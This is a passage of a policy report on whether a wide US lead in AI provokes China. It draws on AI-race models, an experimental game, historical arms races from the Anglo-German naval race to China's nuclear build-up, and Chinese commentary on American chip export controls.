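| The same, plus the player's first-round choice | −0.296 | 0.048 |

Only the last version is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and barely so. In that version, each extra step ahead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. A result this close to the threshold, in one of several exploratory analyses, could easily be due to chance.

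The negative figures also apply only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, adding the interaction of +0.466 to −0.296 gives +0.170. Leaders who had just cut corners did not become more careful as their lead grew, and may have become slightly less careful. This counts against the argument that a large lead gives its holder time for safety, at least if the holder gained that lead by hurrying.

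The game's design makes the effect of position harder to interpret. Everyone started level, and only Unsafe choices moved a player ahead, so the player ahead had chosen Unsafe more often than the opponent. That may explain why the effect was positive in the simpler analyses, since people who cut corners early may just have kept doing so. A real lead can come from better chips or more skilled engineers instead.

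In addition, only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn more in each round. Laggards may therefore have taken more risks because they were afraid of falling behind, or because a setback could no longer affect them. In the models of Armstrong and Stafford, by contrast, a disaster hurts both sides, so even a laggard with no chance of winning has a reason to be careful.

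A stronger pattern was that players responded to their opponents' choices. In the fullest analysis, when a player had last chosen Safe and neither side was unusually far ahead, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). In the statistical model the researchers registered in advance, the corresponding effect was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). In Jervis's spiral, each side similarly reacts to the other's last move. If this pattern also holds between governments, the leading government's visible carelessness may matter more to its rival than the size of its lead.

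People playing for a few pounds are a poor substitute for governments, which have advisers, budgets and years to decide. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with leading AI language models, which followed more extreme policies than the human players. This may matter if governments come to rely on such models for advice about a race.

### What the models leave out

The models' most important omission is a link between the size of the gap and enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same fixed enmity, and Stafford and colleagues also set it before the race begins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, but their main results depend on it. The argument that a large lead worsens the security dilemma rests largely on the claim that the leader's conduct raises its rival's enmity. A model that holds enmity constant excludes this effect, so its finding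 that a wide gap makes the leader safer cannot settle the dispute.

No one has measured enmity between the United States and China on the scale these models use. Measuring it would require knowing how bad each government thinks the other's victory would be compared with a disaster that harmed both. If Chinese leaders expect to lose some trade and prestige from an American victory, enmity is low and even a modest lead may be enough. If they expect it to end their rule, enmity could be close to 1.

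The models also give the laggard few ways to respond. In Armstrong's model a team cannot increase its capability, and in Stafford's both countries learn at a fixed rate at no cost. A real government that falls behind can spend more, build its own chip industry, steal the leader's designs or look for allies. The models omit these efforts to catch up, which are the usual response in a security dilemma, and they also omit sabotage and war. They can help estimate how a lead affects the risk of an accident, but a lead that reduced that risk might still provoke a larger build-up or an attack.

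## What happened when earlier powers sought a large military lead?

Rivals that fall behind usually build up their own arms, a response the formal models leave out. In five great-power rivalries since the 1880s, one state held or sought a large military or technological lead. The other side came close to giving up in only one of them, and relations stayed poor even then. More often, it caught up in the weapons it cared about most or found a cheaper way to offset the lead.

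These five cases probably understate how often a lead deters competition, because historians study the arms races that happened. No arms race would have followed a lead that discouraged every challenger.

### Britain's navy and Germany's

In 1889 Britain adopted the two-power standard, a rule that its battle fleet should at least equal the next two largest combined, which were then those of France and Russia. The policy worked rather well against France. When British and French expeditions confronted each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, France, whose navy was much weaker, withdrew. Six years later the two governments settled their colonial quarrels.

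Germany chose to build up its navy, though Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, did not expect to overtake Britain. According to *The Making of a Naval Race*, Dirk Bönker's article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Tirpitz wanted two German capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for every three British ones. A fleet that size would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and he hoped it would press Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power. Tirpitz regarded the fleet as a deterrent, but Britain, which imported much of its food by sea, saw it as a threat to its survival.

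In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster and more heavily armed than any battleship afloat. The ship also reduced Britain's existing lead. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new design made all earlier battleships obsolete, and Britain had the most of them. Germany could start again from a more equal position. Its first ship of the new type entered service in October 1909, less than three years after Britain's.

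By then the British thought Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, and Germans feared a surprise British attack. Britain approved eight new capital ships in 1909 and raised taxes to help pay for them. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26, four fewer than Tirpitz's ratio required.

Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, said in February 1912 that the British fleet was a necessity and the German one more of a luxury, which caused great offence in Germany. But the next month he told Parliament that Britain would keep 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany and build two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing programme. The lead was large, but Churchill had stated its size, so German planners could work out how Britain would respond if they built more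 ships.

Britain largely settled the naval race by building more ships than Germany. Germany found it increasingly hard to raise the money, and critics at home wanted to put the army first again, which the government did in 1912 and 1913. According to 1914-1918-online, Britain had won almost as soon as the race began, though German naval leaders would not admit it. The two countries still did not reach an agreement. Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, went to Berlin for talks in February 1912, but Britain wanted a cheaper way to stay ahead and Tirpitz would not accept permanent inferiority.

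It is less clear whether the race permanently damaged relations. Diplomats learned to set the naval question aside, and the two governments worked together to contain the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. Bönker does not think the race caused the decision for war in 1914. But he argues that losing it added to a panic among German elites about their country's place in the world, and that without this panic Germany would not have taken the risks it took that July. If so, a rival that has lost a race may be more dangerous than one that is still competing. But the growth of the Russian army also alarmed German leaders, so losing the naval race cannot be the whole explanation.

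Historians also disagree about how far Britain was racing Germany. Many who study the Royal Navy now play down the rivalry, because British planners worried mainly about France and Russia until after 1906 and always had an empire to defend. In Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016), a naval historian argues that it was "a genuine contest" in which each side built ships to stop the other from undermining its aims. Both views can be true of the later years. The revisionists do show that a leading power may build up its forces for reasons unrelated to a particular rival, though that rival will still have to take the buildup into account.

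### The American nuclear monopoly and what followed

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 to August 1949. By the time President Harry Truman tried to reassure other countries by calling the bomb a "sacred trust" in October 1945, Joseph Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build one. He gave the order on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima. Soviet scientists, with help from spies, tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953.

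The American atomic monopoly was of limited use. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and about 170 in 1949. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union. The monopoly also did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948, though it may help explain why his forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city.

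In 1946, while it was ahead, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy everywhere and the United States would give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither country had much reason to trust the other's promise enough to go first, whether that meant halting the Soviet programme or destroying the American bombs. Aschenbrenner's plan to win the AI race and then offer a deal would face the same problem.

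Some Americans wanted to use the lead before it disappeared. According to the military historian Gian Gentile, the idea of striking first if an enemy seemed to be preparing an air attack on the United States became widespread after 1945 and influenced military planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it, because Americans prided themselves on never attacking first. But in August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace. The State Department disowned the speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had offered to destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. The Truman administration considered preventive war and rejected it in 1950, and the Eisenhower administration had also rejected it by the end of 1954.

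The fear of losing a lead can tempt the leading state to attack. American talk of preventive war was loudest after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, when the United States was still far ahead but could see its lead shrinking.

American superiority lasted well into the 1960s. In October 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. His speech exposed Khrushchev's boasts about missiles as false and made clear to Moscow how far behind it was. A year later Khrushchev was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Historians dispute whether he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from invasion or to use missiles he already had to narrow the gap, and he may well have wanted both.

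In 1962 the United States had about 25,500 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300. Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Supporters of nuclear superiority regard this as proof that a lead helps in a crisis. Afterwards a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again.

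The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles at the time of the Cuban missile crisis and more than 1,500 ten years later. The United States had stopped at 1,054. Soviet warheads outnumbered American ones by the end of the 1970s. The Soviet wish to end American superiority was older than the crisis. The government had approved the R-36, one of its main missiles, in the spring of 1962, months earlier. Cuba probably made the programme larger and more urgent, though humiliation over the crisis is usually given as the cause of the build-up.

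The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when they were roughly equal. This counts against the claim that a rival accepts limits only once it knows it is losing. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests fits that claim better, since the United States was then far ahead, but it did not limit how many weapons either side could build. The competition continued even when the two sides were equal. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, describes American nuclear policy in the Cold War as a continuous search for superiority.

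### Keeping computers from the Soviet bloc

The closest precedent for today's chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States and its allies founded it in 1949 to decide which goods their companies could sell to communist countries. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, it restricted computing equipment in particular for 45 years.

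In the 1970s Time reported that Western experts thought Soviet computers were three to ten years behind American ones, depending on the type, and were not catching up. The American government had just blocked the sale of a $13 million computer to the Soviet Union. The argument for blocking it was that modern weapons depended on advanced computers, which is much the same as Sullivan's argument about chips.

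It is hard to know how much of the gap CoCom caused. In *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, Cappiello (2010) concludes that policies on both sides widened it "far more dramatically than anticipated" and hastened the collapse of communism. Soviet decisions contributed considerably. At the end of the 1960s, Moscow decided to give up many of its own designs and copy the IBM System/360, which had gone on sale mid-decade. When the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling the next series. Copying saved the Soviet Union the cost of writing its own software but tied its industry to outdated machines.

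Soviet planners might have chosen differently if they could have bought what they needed. But their factories also had trouble making reliable components, and managers had little reason to use computers well, so imported machines often helped less than Moscow had hoped. Even with free access to Western computers, the Soviet Union would probably still have been behind. Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how much smaller the gap would have been without CoCom, and the claim that CoCom won the Cold War needs one.

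The controls encouraged theft. ChinaTalk notes that, as an unintended result, the Soviets became very good at smuggling and reverse-engineering, or working out a machine's design by taking it apart. In the 1980s, a National Academies panel that reviewed American intelligence called the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology "massive, well financed, and frequently effective". A Japanese and a Norwegian company also sold the Soviet Union machine tools, and the equipment to control them, that could make quieter submarine propellers. Western experts still disagree about how much this helped, because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the tools arrived.

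Disagreement among allies also weakened export controls. After the Korean War began, CoCom restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union, but Britain wanted to trade with China and dropped the extra restrictions in 1957.

The Soviet Union achieved nuclear equality during the same decades in which its computers fell behind. Its planned economy could concentrate the best people and components on missiles at the expense of other industries. Moscow resented the export controls, but none of the main crises of the Cold War arose from them. This suggests that denying a rival technology alarms it less when it can already defend itself by other means.

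The Soviet Union's inferior computers mattered more as conventional weapons came to depend on computing. In 1983, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that his country could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and he doubted that it could have one without a political revolution.

### Missile defence and the fears of 1983

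The weapons that worried Ogarkov resulted from a deliberate American policy. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had far more tanks than NATO, and from 1977 the Pentagon tried to make up for this with better technology: guided weapons, stealth aircraft and sensors that could find targets deep behind the front. President Ronald Reagan then increased military spending sharply. In March 1983 he announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a programme to research weapons that could shoot down Soviet missiles. That November, new American missiles that could reach the Soviet Union arrived in Western Europe.

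Two years earlier, when he headed the KGB, Yuri Andropov had told the chief of East German state security that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. "They are striving for military superiority in order to check us," he said, adding that they would then declare checkmate without a fight. Miles found the remark in East German archives (*The War Scare That Wasn't*). The fear of having to give in to a stronger opponent is easy to overlook, because the leading power can sincerely deny any plan to attack and still not address this fear.

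Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders also feared an actual attack in 1983. That November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, obtained a secret 1990 report on the exercise by the president's intelligence advisory board. The board had little doubt that the Soviets were "genuinely worried", and believed that some Soviet forces were preparing to strike first or hit back. It credited an American air force general, Leonard Perroots, with limiting the danger by not raising his forces' alert level in response.

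Miles argues that there was no war scare. NATO held such exercises every year, and East German officers knew the script beforehand. RYaN, the Soviet system for detecting a surprise attack, was still under development, and its designers did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussed domestic business at its first meeting after the exercise. Six weeks before the exercise, a satellite system had reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer's superiors immediately accepted his judgment that the alarm was false.

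Miles has better evidence of what Soviet leaders thought because his sources are Soviet. The board saw all the American intelligence, which could more easily show that aircraft were on alert than explain why. Some Soviet forces did raise their readiness, and Miles himself describes the mood in Moscow as tense. The American push seems to have caused real fear of coercion and accidental war, but it probably did not bring the Soviet Union close to attacking.

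Reagan took the Soviet fear of attack seriously at the time. In his diary on 18 November he called the Soviets "paranoid about being attacked" and thought his government should tell them that nobody intended to attack them. According to the National Security Archive, he later wondered whether they were scared of the United States, and he wanted to discuss it with them in person.

The Soviet response to SDI is clearer. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* describes it using papers kept by a senior Soviet defence official. In July 1985 Moscow approved a large programme of missile defence and space weapons to match the American one. Most of the projects were older, and the defence industry had combined them with new ones partly to secure money. By 1987 the leadership was losing interest in matching SDI and preferred to defeat it cheaply. One idea was to give a missile five to ten separate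 second stages. Space-based defences work best in the first minutes of flight, when one hit destroys all of a missile's warheads, so dividing the missile early would give them many more targets. The Soviet Union never deployed such a missile, but knowing that countermeasures like this existed made it easier for Moscow to negotiate.

Supporters and critics of SDI both cite the arms agreements that followed as evidence for their view. One view is that SDI confronted the Soviet Union with a race it could not afford and forced it to make concessions. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that SDI's first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, has always thought the programme played some role in ending the Cold War. Podvig thinks SDI hindered the agreements. At Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused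 to limit SDI. The 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles became possible after Moscow stopped insisting on those limits. Podvig also finds no sign that the response to SDI measurably strained the Soviet economy, because most of the projects either predated SDI or never got past the planning stage.

He makes a good case about SDI, but it does not refute the argument for negotiating from strength. The Soviet Union had walked out of talks when the new American missiles reached Europe. Four years later it agreed to abolish that whole class of weapon, and it destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. The American missiles were already deployed, and Moscow could get them removed by giving up its own. SDI was a research programme of uncertain promise that Reagan refused to trade. Gorbachev's wish to cut military spending also mattered, and American weapons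 do not fully explain that wish.

Reagan offered to share missile defences once they worked. Gorbachev replied at Reykjavik that the Americans would not even share oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery. American export controls had made the promise hard to believe, and a country that withholds chips from its rivals today would have similar trouble convincing them that it would share the benefits of superintelligence.

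Podvig's documents also show that SDI strengthened the people in Moscow who wanted an arms race, because Soviet leaders had no good alternative to offer until arms talks resumed. Some projects the defence industry started then outlived the Soviet Union. In 1990 the industry tested a gliding warhead designed to evade defences, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to newer American missile defences.

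### China's nuclear build-up

China kept a small nuclear force for decades. *China's misunderstood nuclear expansion* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) puts its stockpile at about 220 warheads in 2020, or five to six percent of the American total. That same year, China began building silos for more than 300 intercontinental missiles. The US Defense Department estimated that China had more than 500 warheads by May 2023 and would have over 1,000 by 2030.

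American nuclear superiority was long-standing, but the threat from other American weapons had grown. These included accurate conventional missiles, sensors that might find mobile launchers, and missile defences, which the United States was free to expand after it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Washington long maintained that its home defences, with 44 long-range interceptors, were meant for states like North Korea, not China. In January 2025 Trump ordered a much larger system that would also defend against rivals of equal strength, but China's build-up was already well under way.

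An example with invented numbers shows why first-strike weapons and interceptors are more threatening together than apart. Suppose China has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and an American first strike destroys 90. If the United States fires four of its 44 interceptors at each of the remaining ten, it can stop them all, provided the interceptors work. If China had another 300 missiles in silos and the strike still destroyed 90%, 40 would survive. The United States could then engage only 11, so 29 would get through. The extra silos would also make it much harder to destroy 90% of the missiles in a first strike.

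Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, found that such fears were growing in Chinese writings on nuclear strategy. They call the dilemma "entangled" because both nuclear and conventional weapons contribute to it. Chinese strategists increasingly thought that American non-nuclear weapons endangered China's second-strike capability. They also worried more that the United States would use a low-yield nuclear weapon in a war, partly because it had developed new ones and partly because they expected it to rely more on nuclear weapons to offset China's growing conventional strength near its own coast. China's fear thus came from both American strength in some areas and relative American decline in another.

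Fravel and his colleagues found limited evidence that China had changed its strategy of using nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack. But they found that it was developing cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons and other means of disabling American missile defences.

Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that American weapons are the main cause of China's nuclear build-up. China did not build up significantly after SDI in 1983 or after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and American capabilities have improved only gradually since. Silos are also not the most efficient way to counter missile defences. Russia, which had the same worry, developed new kinds of missile instead. Many Chinese nuclear experts neither expected the build-up nor understood it. When foreign researchers found the silos, Chinese state media said they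 were windmills, but if the government had been responding to an American threat, it would have had good reason to say so.

Zhao thinks the decision came from Xi Jinping, who expected relations with Washington to worsen and believed that a larger arsenal would make the United States accept China's political system and coexist with it. He describes Xi as driven by insecurity and ambition.

Silos may be a poor answer to missile defences alone, but the invented example suggests they are a reasonable answer to defences combined with a first strike, and Zhao accepts that they help against the strike itself. The build-up was also less of a surprise abroad, since Cunningham and Fravel (2015) had warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that American weapons could put strong pressure on China to expand its force. But Zhao's point about timing is hard to answer, because if gradual American improvements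 were the whole cause, the Chinese response should have been gradual too. Researchers had already found it difficult to separate the effect of missile defence from other causes of China's anxiety, and Carnegie Endowment's *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (2020) called its relative effect unclear.

The most plausible explanation is that American weapons gave Chinese strategists a lasting reason to want a larger force, and the political rivalry led Xi to build it quickly. If this is right, a technological lead may cause little visible reaction for years, then a large one when relations deteriorate.

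Washington has reacted in turn. Ellis (2025) writes in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* that China's earlier force looked purely defensive, but that recent developments, including about 400 intercontinental missiles, have caused alarm. Some American officials already suspect that China wants the ability to strike first. The silos that make China's force harder to destroy also hold missiles that it could use in an attack, so here too it is hard to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

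### How the cases compare with AI

| Lead | Did the rival catch up? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **British navy, 1889–1914** | Germany did not: 26 dreadnoughts to 45 | Germany put its army first; distrust lasted until the war |
| **American nuclear weapons, 1945–1970s** | The Soviet Union did, in about 25 years | First limits on long-range missiles, in 1972 |
| **Western computers, 1949–1994** | The Soviet bloc did not | Copying and theft, but nuclear equality anyway |
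| **American precision weapons and SDI, 1977–1991** | The Soviet Union did not, but planned cheap countermeasures | Alarm in 1983, treaties in 1987 and 1991 |
| **American precision weapons and missile defence, 2002 onwards** | China is expanding its nuclear force instead | No agreed limits |

In the last three cases, the weaker side avoided competing where the leader was strongest and put its effort into weapons that would protect it even if it stayed behind. If China cannot match American AI, it could do the same by adding missiles, so a lead in AI may start an arms race outside AI.

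AI capabilities are harder to count than battleships were. Naval attachés could count hulls in a shipyard, and a battleship took at least two years to build, so Britain could promise a ratio and Germany could check it. Even so, the British misjudged German shipbuilding in 1909. In AI, only chips can be counted in even roughly this way, so a limit like Churchill's 60 percent is conceivable for compute but not for the best models or for military use.

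Civilian ownership makes AI more like the computers restricted by CoCom export controls than like battleships or atomic bombs. Private shipyards built many of the dreadnoughts, but only navies bought them, so a government could end a build-up by cancelling its orders. AI companies have hundreds of millions of customers besides governments. An American president who wanted to show restraint would have to hold back a large part of the economy.

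Germany took about three years to put its first dreadnought into service after Britain did, the Soviet Union took four years to test an atomic bomb after the United States did, and Soviet computer makers took seven or eight years to copy an IBM design. In AI, rivals can match a leading model within months, but the machines that make advanced chips have proved much harder to copy. A lead in models is therefore closer to Britain's position after 1906, when a new design wiped out much of the value of its old fleet, except that the leader in AI may have to rebuild its lead several times a year.

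## How have China and other states read American statements about the lead?

Chinese officials have read the American goal as containment, a deliberate effort to stop a rival's power from growing. Most Chinese scholars who write about the chip controls agree, but they differ over whether the effort can succeed and how China should respond. The controls seem to have shaped this reading more than Sullivan's words did, though the underlying suspicion predates both.

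It is hard to tell how far the official reading reflects what Chinese leaders believe. Calling a measure containment can rally support at home or help win concessions in trade talks, whether or not the speaker believes it. Scholars give their reasons at greater length, and some advise the government, but they work under censorship and often on state research grants. Their disagreements show what China's leaders allow people to debate, which may differ from what the leaders think. Surveys or interviews would help most, but there appears to be no published survey that asks Chinese officials or citizens what they think the American goal is.

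### What officials said

In May 2022, almost four months before Sullivan's speech, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman urged Washington to give up its obsession with encircling China, according to Xinhua's *US urged to give up its obsession with containing China* (2022). The export controls that the Commerce Department issued in October 2022 made the complaint more specific. Three weeks later, *Facing the 'Dark Skies and Mountainous Terrain' of American Technological Hegemony* (2022), an editorial in the state-run Global Times, accused the United States of trying to weaken or even eliminate China's high-end chip industry to protect its own lead.

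On 6 March 2023, Xi Jinping himself told delegates at an annual political meeting in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China", the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2023) reported. Xi had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public, as Wong, Zhai and Areddy noted in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (2023), so his words carry more weight than another ministry complaint. But he was also explaining China's recent difficulties to a domestic audience, and it was convenient to blame other countries.

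The next day his foreign minister, Qin Gang, called American competition "a reckless gamble" and said that no guardrails could prevent a crash if Washington did not slow down. Rockbridge Report (2023) linked the two men's remarks to grievances over American support for Taiwan and regional military blocs, as well as over technology, including chips.

Sullivan heard the complaint in person when he visited Beijing in August 2024. Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* describes about ten hours of talks with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, who asked for "clear boundaries for national security". Xi urged Washington to view China's progress with a "rational attitude". The Americans replied that the controls were a reaction to military-civil fusion, and one official said real containment would look more like American relations with Russia during the Cold War.

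The denial was harder to believe because a senior American official on the same trip told Bloomberg that the controls had put a ceiling on what China could do, and because the United States was negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese over further limits on China's chipmaking. Chinese officials complained about the controls while insisting that they did not work. The Americans took this as a sign that China was anxious and that the controls were therefore succeeding. They may have been right about the anxiety, but the spiral model also predicts it.

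### Was it the words or the rules?

Sullivan's phrase appears in Chinese writing, usually as a paraphrase. Zhao Minghao (2023), in *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压*, an article on American efforts to hold back China's chip industry, reports Sullivan as saying the United States needs to widen the technological gap with its rivals as far as possible. Sullivan had spoken of maintaining a lead, and his examples were advanced chips. The paraphrase makes the goal sound broader and more active, though it is not unfair, since a state that wants the largest possible lead will widen it when it can.

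Zhao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, calls the speech an important shift in American thinking. He expects Washington to obstruct Chinese research and perhaps even to "push back" progress China has already made. Yet only two sentences of his article discuss the speech, and most of it covers subsidies, controls and alliances. He reports that observers see the October rules as the turning point.

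In March 2025, a Peking University digest of foreign research published a shortened translation of a paper by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Chinese version of Harithas and Schumacher (2025), *美国政府 2022 年至 2024 年的芯片出口管制*, quotes the phrase almost word for word. It also describes the US chip export controls as meant to weaken China's AI capabilities over the long term, and one of its headings translates as "deliberate strangling". The editor's note introduces the controls as an attempt to curb the momentum of Chinese AI.

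When American officials denied containment, Chinese scholars could cite American experts who had described something close to it. Zhao's source for the prediction about pushing China back is the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, and he cites Gregory Allen of CSIS for the view that the October rules were meant to freeze China's own chip development. *美国关键和新兴技术出口管制政策走向研判与对策研究* (Han and Xiong, 2024) uses CSIS reports as the basis for its advice on how China should respond to export controls.

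Some Chinese readers seem not to have noticed the new goal. In November 2025, Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* still described the American aim as keeping China at least two generations behind in chip manufacturing, which resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned three years earlier.

All this suggests that the rules mattered more than the speech, but the two came only three weeks apart, so nobody can fully separate their effects. The speech's main effect was probably on how people read the rules. Without it, a Chinese analyst could have taken them for a tougher version of the old policy.

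### An earlier plan to widen the gap

Chinese military writers had already responded to a similar American plan, the Third Offset Strategy, which US Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel introduced in 2014 to preserve America's military advantage through new technology. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022, including several on that strategy. In 2017, Wang Li of the military electronics company China Electronics Technology Group wrote that the United States was striving to widen the gap with potential opponents. Wang wrote that "being backward means being under the control of others" and that China urgently needed to catch up.

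AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players in 2016. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo's technical principles and military potential. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, warned elsewhere that a country that failed to catch up in military AI might never be able to, because a war might not leave it time. This is direct evidence that Chinese military researchers treat a civilian American success as a military matter, as American officials do with Chinese technology.

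The study found admiration for the United States as well as anxiety. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and they refer to it more often than to all other countries combined, often as a model to copy. China's national AI plan of July 2017 closely resembled two White House documents from the year before. The articles mostly discuss catching up with the United States rather than overtaking it.

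These authors are not a fair sample of Chinese opinion. The study collected articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and many of the authors were officers or defence engineers whose institutions would benefit from larger AI budgets. Even so, a few dissented. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that adopting AI hastily could bring the armed forces "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

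### What Chinese analysts disagree about

Cai and Wang (2025), in *美国对华科技竞争"战争化"策略*, take one of the most hardline views, arguing that the United States is turning technological competition into a form of war to preserve its hegemony. They classify American measures using terms from the study of military coercion. In their account, limits on investment and scientific exchange wear China down, closed markets punish it, export controls deny it the means to compete, and technology alliances isolate it.

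Cai and Wang think the policy is driven by America's fear of losing first place, rather than by fear of an attack. They note that China's economy grew from about 40 percent of America's in 2010 to 64 percent in 2023, and that China now files far more patent applications than America does. A country that fears an attack might be content with a lead that makes it safe, but one that wants to stay first would object to any rival that could overtake it.

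Others see much the same aim but doubt that Washington can achieve it. In *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0*, a study of American policy under Trump and Biden, Zhu and Ling (2025) argue that the United States cannot keep up its present policy for long, because Americans are increasingly divided over China, allies have too little reason to help, and the gap in national power has narrowed. In *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点*, Liu (2024) considers Biden's technology strategy more deceptive and dangerous than Trump's but expects its drawbacks to outgrow its benefits. These views are a problem for the argument that a large lead discourages a rival, because a rival that expects the leader's effort to weaken has a reason to keep competing.

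Writers who take a harsh view of American intentions often give moderate advice. Qin and Jiang (2023), in *拜登政府对华技术地缘政治竞争*, think that Washington wants to break the momentum of China's rise by blocking it in advanced technology and replacing it in cheaper goods, but they still recommend openness and healthy competition between the two powers. An opinion article on Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, argues that if Washington wants to cut China off to stifle its long-term growth, China should work to stay connected.

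Debate in China was livelier in the months after the first export controls than the official statements suggest. Zhang and Welch (2023) translated several contributions in *Elite China Reacts to Export Controls*. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, said that containment could not halt China's progress. The chip analyst Gu Wenjun accepted that China had to retaliate in some way but warned it not to cut itself off from global suppliers "in a fit of rage", since this would help Washington isolate it.

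Wu Zihao, an engineer who had worked for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, was much gloomier. He calculated that even with unlimited state support, China could at best make 28-nanometre chips entirely on Chinese equipment by 2030. Those would be less advanced than the chips it was already making on foreign machines. He attacked the boastful nationalism known as "wolf-warrior" and advised China to wait quietly until it was strong enough to challenge the existing order. His article disappeared from WeChat and other platforms within a day, so the published debate is probably narrower than the private one.

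Chinese scholars are also divided on which American measures are defensive. Cai and Wang call subsidies and research funding defensive and export controls offensive. *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, by two Chinese economists, calls controls defensive because they stop technology from spreading, and industrial policy offensive because it builds strength. Zhao treats both as parts of one effort to hold China back. These writers give Washington little credit for building up its own industry instead of blocking China's. The American subsidies blurred that difference, because companies that accepted them had to agree not to make major deals for ten years that would expand China's chipmaking.

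### A security dilemma, seen from Tsinghua

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025), written for a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies John Herz's idea of the security dilemma to American and Chinese AI. Xiao acknowledges that China's own industrial plans and military rise made Washington more cautious, and says that China in turn sees American controls as an attempt to contain its AI, preserve US hegemony and deny it a "legitimate right to technological progress".

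If Cai and Wang are right, China has little to discuss with Washington except an American retreat. If both sides are caught in a security dilemma, they have something to negotiate. Xiao proposes that each side define the sensitive areas in which it will not cooperate and stop expanding them, while the two work together on AI safety. Wang Yi asked Sullivan for something similar. Both Xiao and Wang Yi focus on how many technologies the United States restricts, and neither asks it to limit the size of its lead.

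Xiao wrote the article in English as a reply to an American scholar, so it may be more conciliatory than what Chinese experts tell their own government. It also doesn't mention Taiwan or military-civil fusion, the two subjects that make Americans most suspicious.

### Two fears about ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, less than eight weeks after the October rules, may have alarmed Beijing as much as any American speech did. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that its success made China worry about losing ground to the United States and about the security of the regime, because a chatbot can spread ideas that the Communist Party does not control. China responded by both regulating generative AI and promoting its own. The later success of the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed the Americans, which Zeng sees as the start of a more intense phase of the race.

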